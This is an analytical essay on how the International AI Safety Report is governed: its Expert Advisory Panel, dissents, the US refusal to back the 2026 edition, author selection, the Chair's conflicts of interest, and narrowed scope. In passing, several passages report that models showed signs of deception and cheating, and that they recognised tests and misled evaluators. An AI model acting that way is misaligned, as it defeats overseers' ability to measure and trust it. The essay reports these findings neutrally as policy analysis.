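Only Britain pays for the Report, but many other governments comment on the drafts. About 30 countries each nominate one person to the Expert Advisory Panel, as do the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. Panel members can argue with Bengio about the text but can't overrule him.

### Nominations, meetings and drafts

In its 2024 principles, the UK government reserved 31 seats for the participants in the Bletchley summit, apparently counting the EU as one, and another for the UN. The OECD joined in time for the 2025 edition. Each government or organisation chooses its own member, and the principles give Britain no power to reject anyone. But Britain decided which countries could nominate a member, because the seats went to those it had invited to Bletchley. The principles call for a review of the membership after every summit,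 but in July 2025, two summits later, the only countries with seats were the same 30.

The Panel should meet at least twice during work on each report. Bengio chairs the meetings, where members comment on drafts, and they later see a near-final version. Two meetings leave little time to discuss a long document in detail, so written comments, which the secretariat collates, probably matter more. Members can also influence a report before drafting begins. In the interim report, which the UK government published in May 2024, Bengio thanked the Panel for comments that first shaped the scope and later improved the full draft.

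In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the Panel's job more narrowly, writing that it "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach. This probably makes it easier for governments to take part, since a nominee can assure her minister that taking part has not committed the country to anything.

Members also have the task of sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries. The principles do not mention this task, but the British government included it in its July 2025 list of the people who advise Bengio. Officials who have to promote a report at home have some reason to want one that their ministers like.

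### How a disagreement gets into print

Paragraphs 31 to 33 of the principles set out what happens when Panel members disagree about the content.

1. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus.
2. If the members still disagree after their meetings, Bengio decides.
3. The members receive a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees may add a note of dissent, as a footnote or in an appendix.

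The Panel does not vote, and nobody has to answer a member's dissent. Its members probably have the most influence while Bengio is still seeking consensus. He would presumably rather not publish a government's objection, so a member who threatens one may get a concession on a small point. A threat from China or the United States would matter more than one from a small country. British officials in the secretariat also take part in these negotiations, which gives the British government another opportunity to suggest wording.

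The main text of the interim report ends with two notes of disagreement from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, under the heading "Differing views". None of the other 31 members has a note there. Seoighe worked for Science Foundation Ireland, which funds research with public money. His comments to Bengio during the search for consensus are not public, but he still disagreed when he saw the near-final version.

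In one note Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the writers had said the future of AI was not predetermined, but he worried that their language made the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might therefore pay less attention to the report. His objection was more about persuasion than evidence, and Bengio could reasonably have replied that the tone should follow from the findings. A British minister focused on growth might well have made the same complaint. Bengio evidently did not change the tone enough to satisfy Seoighe, which is some evidence that he could resist such pressure, at least from Ireland.

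In his other note, Seoighe asked that future editions assess the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the circulation of information, and that they cover possible regulation as well as technical fixes. He also said the report had a significant omission, its lack of attention to human rights assessments, which developers would carry out before building or deploying a system. The request had little visible effect. In his note on plans for the next report, printed two pages earlier, Bengio promised more on global inequality in AI and on the environment but did not mention rights assessments. The 2025 edition had no section on these assessments, and the 2026 edition left broader concerns about human rights to other bodies.

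Seoighe still held his seat in July 2025, after his dissent. Neither of the full editions has a section of differing views, but members could have used footnotes instead, so the missing section does not prove that everyone was content. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and the other contributors said they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major". They may have handled these disagreements in the main text, since the principles require reports to describe disputes among experts and the reasons for them. Such descriptions help readers who want to know the evidence on each side more than those who want to know which government held which view.

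### Who sits on the Panel

In July 2025 the Panel had 33 seats but 31 members, because Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone. The table below groups members by the job shown on the government's list. Officials work for a ministry, a government agency or an intergovernmental body. Academics work for a university or research institute, whoever funds it. The last row includes everyone else.

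| Group | Members | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| National officials | 15 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| International officials | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |
| Academics | 7 | Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea, Spain |
| Others | 6 | Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine |

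The list gives the South Korean member the same job title as the Nigerian one, apparently by mistake, so the count uses his post at Seoul National University from the 2025 edition. A few other cases are debatable. The Dutch, Rwandan and Ukrainian members work for advisory or policy bodies with some connection to government, and including them would raise the number of officials from 18 to 21. The Irish and Israeli members work for agencies that fund research and innovation, and moving them to the last row would lower the number to 16. Either way, officials are a majority of the 31 members.

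The executive summary of the 2026 edition counts the governments' nominees among "over 100 independent experts", but the officials among them are hardly independent of their own governments, even if most are independent of Britain. The Turkish member, for instance, was his ministry's director general for European Union and foreign relations, and the Nigerian member advised a minister. An academic nominee may feel freer to disagree with his government, though it still chose him and could choose somebody else next time.

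Bengio wrote in the interim report that he had intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. This rule apparently did not apply to people nominated by governments, since Japan's nominee on the Panel for that report was Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. The exception mattered less from the 2025 edition onward, when companies could review drafts openly.

Britain nominated Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, to the Panel for the interim report. By the 2025 edition, Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser in DSIT, held the British seat, and he still held it in July 2025. DSIT, which paid for the Report and housed most of its secretariat, therefore also had its own adviser on the Panel.

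This arrangement has some merit. When a DSIT official makes his case at a Panel meeting, representatives of other governments can hear it and answer, which they cannot do if he speaks privately to the secretariat. A chief scientific adviser, whose job is to assess evidence, was also a better choice than an official responsible for growth policy. Still, seven countries sent academics, and Britain could have done the same without losing much.

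### Do thirty governments dilute the influence of one?

Whether having so many governments on the Panel weakens Britain's influence depends on how much they agree. Suppose 30 governments push a sentence in unrelated directions with similar strength, and Bengio gives each equal weight. The pushes mostly cancel out, and their average is typically less than a fifth as strong as one government's push (one divided by the square root of 30 is about 0.18). If all 30 want the same change, their pushes don't cancel out and the Panel provides no protection.

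Governments agree on some subjects and not on others. If Britain wanted the writers to say less about discrimination, the EU's nominee would have reason to object, because the EU's AI law deals with discrimination. If Britain wanted a softer sentence about companies' voluntary commitments, the EU might object again, but governments without an AI law might welcome the change. If a passage criticised governments in general, for example for preparing slowly for AI, almost every official on the Panel might prefer milder wording.

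The Panel therefore dilutes Britain's political interests but also adds those of other governments. This may improve balance, since the governments of Kenya and Chile have different concerns from Britain's, but it doesn't remove political influence from the text.

The dilution argument also covers only what Britain says through its own Panel member. Britain alone has influence through the secretariat and through its power to renew Mila's contract and Bengio's appointment. Canada's nominee, for example, has no say over either renewal and cannot tell which edits the secretariat suggested before the draft reached her.

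The other governments may be better able to notice British interference than to counterbalance it. Since the members see both a draft and a near-final version, they could notice if a passage that was inconvenient for Britain disappeared in between. The membership is stable enough for them to learn what to look for, as 27 of the 33 seats had the same occupant in July 2025 as in the 2025 edition. A suspicious member could ask Bengio for an explanation and, under the 2024 rules, publish a dissent if the explanation was unsatisfactory. But the member would have to compare the versions closely enough to spot the change, and most members probably look first at whatever concerns their own country.

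### The contrast with the climate panel

Governments have much more formal power at the IPCC. Its member governments approve each major report's summary for policymakers line by line, at a meeting the scientists also attend. The governments decide by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole rather than line by line.

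The IPCC's approach gives its summaries more political backing, because a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss it later as the opinion of a few academics. But governments can weaken a finding or leave it out of the summary, and the final wording may be whatever the most reluctant delegation could accept. Approval also takes time, which is a bigger problem for a report on AI than for one on the climate.

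Bengio can move faster because he can decide alone. Writing for the 2025 edition had already ended when the AI company OpenAI published early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than its predecessors in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note to the front of the edition that explained the results and warned readers that AI had gained capabilities since the authors finished their risk assessments. It also mentioned R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January, the month of publication. Thirty delegations probably could not have negotiated the note in time.

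The Report gets weaker backing in return, because the principles contain no step at which governments approve or sign the text. In the press release for the 2026 edition, distributed by PR Newswire, Bengio's office said that an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from these governments and organisations "backed" the Report. That is a fair description, but a government can nominate someone to a panel without agreeing with what the panel reviews. France or India could truthfully say that it had never approved a finding that became inconvenient.

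The two designs also protect against different kinds of influence. Line-by-line approval makes the IPCC's summaries less independent of governments as a group, but it limits what any one government can do quietly, because the others must see any change to the wording. With the Report, the governments together cannot force Bengio to make a change, but Britain, which supplies his staff, can suggest changes without telling the rest. A reader who worries mainly about Britain might therefore prefer the IPCC's system, even though it would give British delegates a formal say over the wording, which they do not have now.

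### The American refusal

The United States took part in the Report from the start, with Saif Khan of the Commerce Department as its Panel member for both the interim report and the 2025 edition. By July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term, the government's list named Abby Warren in his place. She was the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for artificial intelligence and technology. So the new administration did not withdraw from the Report when it took office.

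The Trump administration declined to back the final text of the 2026 edition, according to a report by TIME's Harry Booth that his colleague Perrigo (2026) relayed in the newsletter *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*. Bengio confirmed the refusal and said that the United States had given feedback on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment.

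Readers of the 2026 edition could easily miss the refusal, because its account of the Panel does not mention it. The edition names 29 countries after the word "including", and the United States is not among them. Bengio's website also puts the number of nominating countries at 29, so the omission was not a mistake. Since governments have no text to sign under the 2024 principles, the refusal seems to have meant in practice that the United States withdrew its name from the Panel.

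The reason is unknown. The administration may have disliked something in the text, such as how much attention it gave to risk. It may also have been avoiding international commitments in general, and there is better evidence for this. In September 2025, the United States told the UN Security Council that it strongly opposed every multilateral initiative to govern AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. People from the Canadian and Chinese safety institutes spoke that month at AI Safety Connect, an event held alongside the UN General Assembly, but no American official did (Axios, 2025). In January 2026, weeks before the Report came out, the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

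But a general dislike of global rules does not fully explain why the administration refused to back the Report, which is not a treaty and recommends no policies. The administration also took part in some international discussions of AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts that a White House adviser spoke at the UN's dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026 and emphasised adoption and economic growth. The two explanations are also compatible, since an administration suspicious of such projects would probably read the drafts less charitably.

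If the 2024 procedure still applied, Warren could have taken the milder step of staying on the Panel and publishing a note of dissent, as Seoighe had done. Readers would have learned what the United States objected to, which the withdrawal did not reveal, and Bengio could have replied in the next edition. The withdrawal also shows that a government can comment on drafts, perhaps get some of the changes it wants, and then keep its name off the report. Nobody outside the process knows whether the 2026 edition contains any changes the Americans suggested.

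Bengio published the edition without American support, which shows that the United States had no veto. Most of the leading AI developers are based there, and a timid chair might have delayed the edition or cut material until the American government agreed. It would be stronger evidence of his independence if he had refused particular changes the Americans demanded, but neither side has said publicly that this happened.

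The episode shows much less about independence from Britain. The British government wanted the edition to appear, and Narayan wrote in his foreword that he was delighted to present it. It would have appeared however much influence Britain had over the wording. The refusal would be more informative if Britain had asked the authors to soften the text to keep the Americans' support. Ministers might have been tempted to ask, since they had sided with Washington at the Paris summit a year earlier. If they did ask, either the authors turned them down or no acceptable change would have been enough, and outsiders cannot tell which.

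The American departure may have made the Report more dependent on its host. The United States could easily have paid for the whole project, and its nominee was one of the few whose objections Britain could not have ignored. Without the United States, 28 other governments still watch what Britain does, but the authors have one fewer government to turn to if British ministers lose interest.

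## Whether the choice of authors tilts the Report

Bengio chooses the people who write the Report, and his choices could tilt it even if the British government played no part. If he appointed 33 writers who all expected AI to escape human control within a decade, their report could be unbalanced even though they had decided every word independently of the government. Britain would be responsible for the tilt only if it had appointed Bengio to produce that tilt, or if its officials had later steered his choices.

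### How Bengio chooses people

In its 2024 principles, the UK government told the Chair to appoint writers with a range of backgrounds and expertise, and asked for a process that included experts "across a breadth of views". The Chair also appoints senior advisers, who give the writers direction and support. The secretariat handles recruitment and advises him on which writers to pick. The principles do not require him to advertise the posts or explain his choices, and set no rules for choosing outside reviewers.

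The breadth of contributors' views is hard to check because nobody publishes what each one thinks, but their employers are a rough guide. The table sorts the writing teams, including their leaders, by the employers listed in Bengio (2025) and Bengio and colleagues (2026).

| Employer | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and academic research institutes | 19 | 17 |
| Specialist groups on AI risk, policy or trends | 7 | 10 |
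| General think tanks | 2 | 2 |
| British public research bodies | 1 | 2 |
| Independent | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 33 |

The specialist groups in 2026 include Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Forethought, which studies how society might handle very advanced AI. People who join such groups tend to take extreme risks seriously, so their larger share of the team probably made it slightly more concerned about those risks. The shift is small, and classifying a few people differently would erase it.

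Some writers who left before the 2026 edition had specialised in problems outside its narrower scope. Deborah Raji is known for auditing biased systems, Emma Strubell for measuring AI's energy use, and Chinasa Okolo for her work on AI in poorer countries. The change in scope is probably the main reason they are not on the 2026 team, though some may have been too busy. Only 13 of the 33 writers had worked on the previous edition, so Bengio was able to change much of the team.

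The two British public bodies are the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), through which the government funds ambitious research. ARIA's writer, Nicole Wheeler, was at the University of Birmingham when she worked on the 2025 edition, so that row has one more writer because she changed jobs. About a third of the 2026 writers work for organisations based in Britain, but most of these are universities or non-profits, and no writer lists AISI or a ministry as an employer.

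Of the 24 senior advisers in 2026, 20 work at universities or research institutes, and all but one had advised on the previous edition. The AI developers have no writers or senior advisers on the list, but they take part as reviewers. OpenAI did not review the 2025 edition but joined the reviewers in 2026. Some of the civil society reviewers were not really outsiders, because SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and three others also employ people who wrote the edition.

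### Contributors who disagree about extreme risk

The contributors' range of views is clearer from who they are than from where they work. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and began warning about the dangers of AI, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long argued that people could lose control of it. They also include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about the risks and hype surrounding AI, with Sayash Kapoor. Kapoor was a writer on both full editions of the Report.

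In an interview reported by Ali in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Kapoor complained of a drastic shift from evidence-based safety to arguments based on "speculation and existential risks". Yet he praised the 2025 edition as an important, evidence-based overview. He said its value lay in showing a global consensus on the risks among experts with "wildly different opinions", and that setting out their disagreements was also helpful.

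Kapoor also led that edition's section on open models, which outsiders can download and modify. He argued there that people should judge such a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing technology already allows. His example was a 2023 MIT class that showed malicious actors could use a language model to create a bioweapon. He pointed out that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia, so the model had added little. A team chosen to exaggerate AI's dangers would probably not have given him this subject.

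Still, a senior adviser's name on the list shows only that Bengio asked for advice, and Narayanan could be there even if Bengio took none of his. Of these four, only Kapoor drafted text, and Bengio, who has the final say, is firmly among those worried about AI's risks. He had already called publicly for a pause in training the most powerful models when Britain appointed him in November 2023.

Even a balanced team would have trouble producing a balanced summary, because the research itself leans towards concern. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that sceptics of existential risk get a good deal of media coverage, but that hardly any scholarly publications develop their position rigorously. Researchers who think that loss of control is a fantasy are unlikely to spend years writing papers about it. Writers who summarise the literature will therefore find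 more material on the worried side, however many sceptics there are. They can correct for this by describing the disagreement among experts, as the 2024 principles require. In the interim report, for instance, the UK government published the view of some experts that a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome.

### The Chair's other posts

In June 2025, while Bengio was planning the 2026 edition, he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI systems designed to understand the world rather than act in it. He thinks such systems could oversee AI agents. LawZero names the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn among its early donors. The Gates Foundation later made a grant of undisclosed size, which helped raise LawZero's funding from US$30 million at launch to more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs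 Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Fortune (2026) described the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as existential-risk funders.

Bengio is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, whose donors have given it dozens of times more than the £720,000 that DSIT agreed to pay Mila for the 2026 edition. This gives him a possible conflict of interest, because LawZero's work looks more valuable if the Report describes loss of control as a serious danger and existing safeguards as weak. He probably founded LawZero because he already held these views, so the donors need not have changed his mind. But he still has the final say over a survey of the field in which his organisation raises money.

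This conflict has nothing to do with British money, but it could lead to the text a British minister would want, because Kyle also wanted attention paid to loss of control. If the 2026 edition gave that subject too much space, a reader could not tell whether the cause was Bengio's convictions, LawZero's interests or the British government's priorities.

Another of Bengio's positions ties him directly to the Report's host. In July 2025 AISI announced the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* named Bengio as one of seven members of the project's advisory board. The project's funders and partners include ARIA, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, which also gave money to LawZero.

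In the same announcement, officials cited the 2025 edition as a reason the research was urgent. AISI thus used the Report to justify its fund and asked the Report's Chair to help guide the fund, while AISI staff ran most of the Report's secretariat. An eminent researcher is a natural choice for such a board. The post gives AISI no authority over his text, but it gives him another reason to stay on good terms with AISI. The contributors' page of the 2026 edition lists his affiliations with his university, LawZero and Mila, but not with the Alignment Project.

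Bengio has also helped to write rules for AI companies. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) noted that Bengio chaired a working group for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, which was meant to help companies follow the EU's AI law. His group dealt with technical ways to reduce the largest risks, a subject the Report also covers. Any bias from this work would favour the EU rather than the British government, because a Chair who helped to write the code would naturally like to read that its methods work.

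Bengio tries to keep his roles apart in public. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said, as a researcher and not as Chair, that it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement on AI, and compared this with managing nuclear risks. Earlier in the interview, he said without that qualification that slow progress on safeguards "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", which is close to a call for action, though he did not say which action. Few readers will remember which remarks he made as a researcher. His advocacy is still mild evidence that he is independent of Britain, whose ministers had refused to sign even a non-binding declaration in Paris.

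### What contributors disclose

Under paragraph 7 of the 2024 principles, reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. The editions include names and affiliations, and sometimes a little more. For example, Bengio's 2025 list includes a note that Pascale Fung advised on the edition before taking up her role at Meta. But no edition seems to have public declarations of interest.

A professor who owns shares in an AI company or advises one for a fee could still be listed only with a university affiliation. The 2026 edition thanks about 70 informal reviewers without even naming their employers. One is James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and readers who don't recognise his name would not know he has a stake in the subject.

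Declarations would also reveal links to the host. The Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million, more than DSIT agreed to pay Mila for the whole 2026 edition. A university researcher who hopes for such a grant may care much more about AISI's opinion than about her modest fee for drafting a few pages. There is no sign that any writer applied for one, but a list of recent and pending grants would show whether any did, and would cost almost nothing to print.

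### Too much speculation or too little about present harms

Critics have objected to the Report's balance from two directions. One common complaint is that debates about AI give too much weight to speculative dangers, but critics seldom apply it to the Report in detail. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a typical example, argues that ideas such as superintelligence receive "outsized attention" while existing models already need urgent governance, but it is discussing the wider debate. Seoighe's dissent over the Report's negative tone is still the nearest thing to a formal complaint about the Report itself.

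In reply, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until the past year, when models showed early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. This is a good reason to cover such behaviour but a weaker reason to expect a catastrophe, because a model that cheats on a test may be a long way from one that people cannot switch off. In any case, the 2025 edition gave loss of control no special prominence, with about ten pages on it, eight on bias and eleven on the environment.

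Roel Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, published a detailed critique a week after the 2025 edition appeared. He argued that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users, its operators and the rules they follow, so nobody can establish it by examining a model alone. For example, an accurate facial recognition system can be very dangerous because someone may use it to persecute a minority, while an inaccurate weather model can be safe enough for aviation because pilots train for sudden changes. He thought the writers had confused a model's reliability with safety and had therefore concentrated on technical fixes. He also objected that they wrote about users' intentions when developers were better placed to foresee malfunctions.

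His argument about reliability is convincing, but it applies only partly to the Report. As Dobbe acknowledged, the writers pointed to the need for system safety and discussed competitive pressure and the information that companies keep from governments. Much of the technical emphasis also followed from the task that governments set at Bletchley. Before that meeting, critics had a similar worry about its agenda. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* argued that technologists would naturally find the latest systems more interesting than "duller – but more immediate – harms", and that governments could provide a counterweight.

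Dobbe's complaint about procedure is harder to answer. He noted that the writers listed risks without discussing whether the list was complete or how they had chosen them. This matters for independence as well as balance. If the writers explained why they included or left out each subject, a reader could judge whether the reasons were scientific. Without an explanation, a reader can't tell an omission that suits the host from one made for lack of space.

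Bengio seems to have taken Dobbe's critique seriously, or at least to have welcomed him into the process. Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, and one of its four core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, wrote a paper with him in 2024 on finding hazards in AI systems. But including critics did not mean adopting their priorities. Dobbe had wanted more attention to environmental harm, and the 2026 edition dropped the environment as a separate subject.

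### Company sources and preprints

The principles allow writers to cite work that has not passed peer review if it is of high quality. A sceptic could object that this lets weak or self-interested research into the Report, especially from AI companies. The interim report marks some references with an asterisk, apparently those to company publications that had not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Of 86 consecutive references, mostly for the chapter on capabilities, 24 have the mark.

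Some of these are harmless. Anthropic is a good source for the fact that it signed a deal with Google. It is less reliable on how well its own models perform, and the problem is worse for dangerous capabilities, where outsiders often lack access. The 2026 edition drew on AI companies' security analyses for evidence of real cyberattacks, and on companies' decisions after their own tests for evidence about biological weapons. The resulting bias could go either way, since a company might play down a danger to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to make its product seem powerful.

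Leaving out preprints, which researchers release before peer review, would create a different distortion. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review confined to peer-reviewed work, warned that this restriction excluded a significant part of AI safety research. Preprints are also common elsewhere in policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined research cited in comments to regulators and found that 401 of 921 preprints (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. More may follow, because the recent ones have had little time. Even so, a regulator who relied on those preprints was mostly relying on work that no journal or conference had yet accepted.

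The writers were probably right to use both kinds of source, since a report confined to peer-reviewed studies would describe models that few people still use. They could make the weaker evidence easier to spot by stating in the text, not only in the references, when a finding about a company's model comes only from that company.

### The refusal to recommend policies

The Report does not tell governments what to do. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser, defended this restraint by saying that the Report aims to provide a "ground truth". Governments that disagree about regulation can then start from the same facts. The restraint also makes it easier for Kapoor and Hinton to contribute to the same document, since they would probably disagree about policy even more than about evidence.

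Dobbe's critique illustrates a drawback of limiting the Report to describing evidence. He started from the 2025 edition's finding that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs, and concluded that for many safety-critical uses it may be better not to use general-purpose AI at all. That is a practical suggestion which a hospital or a regulator could consider. Even if the Report's writers had agreed with all of his reasoning, they would have had to leave out his conclusion and let policymakers work out what followed from the evidence.

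### Whether the critics blame Britain

None of these critics accuses the British government of shaping the text, and there seems to be no substantial published accusation that it did. Dobbe attributes the technical framing to the dominance of computer scientists and software engineers in the field. The political pressure he describes comes from Trump's deregulation and lobbying by technology companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) criticized the British-led format but also credited the Report with accomplishing a great deal in a short time.

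This silence is modest evidence in Britain's favour. Kapoor and Narayanan work at universities and often criticise other people's claims about AI, so they would probably have spoken up if an official had rewritten their work. But they could not have objected to changes they never heard about. Their silence has not made the Report look less British, though. The article on Princeton's website in which Kapoor praised it calls it a "U.K. government report".

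Britain probably affected the Report's balance most by appointing Bengio. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, and LeCun considers fears of extinction greatly exaggerated. If LeCun had led the Report, it would very likely have presented loss of control as less of a danger, even with the same rules and many of the same writers. But LeCun worked for Meta at the time and would have been an awkward choice to assess AI companies, so Britain had a legitimate reason to prefer Bengio, whatever it thought of Bengio's views.

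## Whether the text drifted between 2025 and 2026

The two full editions differ a good deal. The 2026 edition is shorter, covers fewer risks and has a foreword by a different British minister. Bengio chaired both, so Britain's choice of him cannot by itself explain the differences. In the year between them, the British government turned toward growth and security.

A change between editions counts as drift if it follows the host's policy and neither new evidence nor an editorial reason explains it. Drift toward British policy would mean more text on security and economic growth, less on bias and rights, and softer warnings. The definition has to allow for new evidence because AI changed so much during the year. If models became much better at breaking into computers, for example, a stronger warning about cyberattacks would show only that the writers had kept up with the evidence.

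### Which subjects stayed and which went

The table shows the subjects that the International AI Safety Report covered in 2025 and 2026. The page counts are estimated from the start pages in each contents list.

| Subject | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 5 | 5 | Kept, with a new title |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 | Kept |
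| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 | Kept |
| Reliability | 4 | 5 | Kept |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 | Kept |
| Labour markets | 9 | 5 | Kept |
| Bias | 8 | – | Dropped |
| Environment | 11 | – | Dropped |
| Privacy | 5 | – | Dropped |
| Copyright | 5 | – | Dropped |
| Market concentration | 5 | – | Dropped |
| Global research divide | 4 | – | Dropped |
| Human autonomy | – | 7 | Added |
| Open-weight models | 8 | 6 | Moved from risks to risk management |
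| Societal resilience | – | 8 | Added under risk management |

The dropped subjects, excluding the last two rows, had filled 38 of the 87 pages on risks. Their removal made the Report look much more like a document about security. Kyle had said in Munich that AISI would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These three subjects took up 30% of the pages on risks in 2025 and 43% in 2026.

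But that rise comes entirely from cutting other subjects. Among the seven subjects in both editions, the same three took up 53% of the pages in 2025 and 50% in 2026. An official who wanted more about weapons and hackers would have been disappointed, because those sections did not grow. Of the seven, labour markets lost the most space, which a minister promoting AI adoption might have welcomed.

The new title in the first row is weak evidence of British influence. "Harm to individuals through fake content" became "AI-generated content and criminal activity" in the year AISI set up a team on criminal misuse. However, the 2025 section already covered fraud, blackmail and child abuse images, so the new title may just describe the content better.

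Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the 2026 report's scope is narrower, and give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of omitted topics. They also dropped the sections on market concentration and the research divide, but don't mention either topic in the footnote.

The main concern about market concentration in the 2025 report was that banks and hospitals might all rely on a few AI systems, so that one bug could cause failures in many places at once. The 2026 section on reliability keeps part of this concern, warning that AI agents built on the same model may fail together. The 2026 section on cyberattacks also has a box on tampering, which could give a small group covert influence over very capable models, but neither passage is about the market.

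The discussion of the research divide shifted from who builds AI towards who uses it and who gains from it. The 2025 edition warned that much of the world could come to depend on China and a few Western countries. The 2026 edition's section on labour markets gives adoption rates from over 50% in Singapore to under 10% in many poorer economies, and cites an estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. A government keen on adoption would probably prefer the newer subject, though the findings are not encouraging.

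Bias and privacy now appear mainly as examples. A table of reliability problems includes biased medical information and an AI agent that sent a user's private image to an outside tool.

### The stated reasons for narrowing

At the end of 2024 the writers had not yet decided what later reports would cover. In his 2026 foreword, Bengio explained that the team had narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", both because high uncertainty about emerging risks makes careful analysis of them especially valuable and because a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a new UN scientific panel on AI. The 2026 edition also cites the Bletchley Declaration's distinction between frontier risks and broader concerns in support of the narrower scope.

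The writers were open about the change, but some readers missed it. Computer Weekly (2026) wrongly reported that the new edition covered AI's impact on the environment. Computer Weekly had correctly said the same of the 2025 edition, so its journalists may have reused their earlier description.

The appeal to Bletchley is a good answer to suspicions about Labour's later policy, but it does not explain why the report changed when it did. The 2025 edition had the same mandate and included eight pages on bias. If the mandate allowed both a broad report and a narrow one, something else must have persuaded the team to change in 2025.

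The argument from uncertainty is weaker, because it doesn't match the subjects the team chose. The 2025 report listed several harms that were already well established: scams, sexual images made without consent or depicting children, biased outputs, unreliability and privacy violations. A report on the least understood risks could have left out all of these, but the 2026 edition dropped only bias and privacy.

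Bias is also an unsettled subject. The 2025 edition said it was unclear how to measure bias in general, or how anyone would know when they had reduced it enough. AI's environmental impact grows with the computing power developers use, so frontier AI contributes to it at least as directly as to loneliness among users of companion apps, which the 2026 edition covers under human autonomy.

Because of this mismatch, the phrase "emerging risks" doesn't give enough of an editorial reason for the choice of subjects to rule out drift. The mismatch doesn't show that Britain chose them, though, since teams often decide what to write about and look for a principle afterwards.

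### The same risks a year later

The text could also have drifted in how it treats subjects covered in both years. The two Key Updates of late 2025 show when some of the changes happened.

The warnings about loss of control became more concrete. The 2025 edition reported "modest" progress in the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control. The First Key Update described a few studies, mainly in laboratories, in which models recognised a test and misled the people running it. The 2026 edition reported that models now regularly recognise tests, which makes their abilities harder to measure. Both full editions say that current systems cannot cause a loss of control, and both mention experts who take the risk of human extinction seriously.

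One change made the 2026 section on loss of control milder. The 2025 edition described three groups of experts, who thought loss of control implausible, likely, or unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition describes two groups, the second of which thinks such scenarios likely enough to "merit attention". It no longer lists the experts who expect loss of control as a separate group. The British government had no obvious reason to want this change, since Kyle had been drawing attention to the danger. The writers probably made it to save space.

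The most striking evidence on biological misuse in the 2025 report was that OpenAI's o1 produced plans for making known biological threats that evaluators preferred to experts' plans 72% of the time. OpenAI raised its own rating of the risk from low to medium. The 2026 report cited a study in which a newer OpenAI model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

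The stronger warning follows from this evidence, so it isn't drift. The advice to policymakers did become friendlier to industry. The 2025 report said that rapid progress would create "urgent policy challenges". In the 2026 report, the key challenge was to manage the risks "while promoting beneficial scientific applications", which is language a ministry for growth might use. But the 2025 section had also begun with the benefits to science, and the 2026 section includes the awkward finding that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

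The 2025 edition described the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks as "growing but currently limited", while the 2026 edition reports "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers were using AI. One developer had reported an attacker who automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. The 2026 edition still does not say that AI had made attacks worse overall, because AI's effect could not be separated from other causes. It also warns that broad restrictions might weaken national security by slowing defenders. This warning sounds like British policy after February 2025, but the 2025 edition, finished in December 2024, contains a similar one about restricting research on attacks.

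On labour markets, the text moved against the government's interests. The First Key Update said in October that figures for jobs and wages had "changed little" overall. The 2026 edition again found no effect on total employment, but added several studies in which conditions were worsening for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. One of them, a British study, found that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior jobs.

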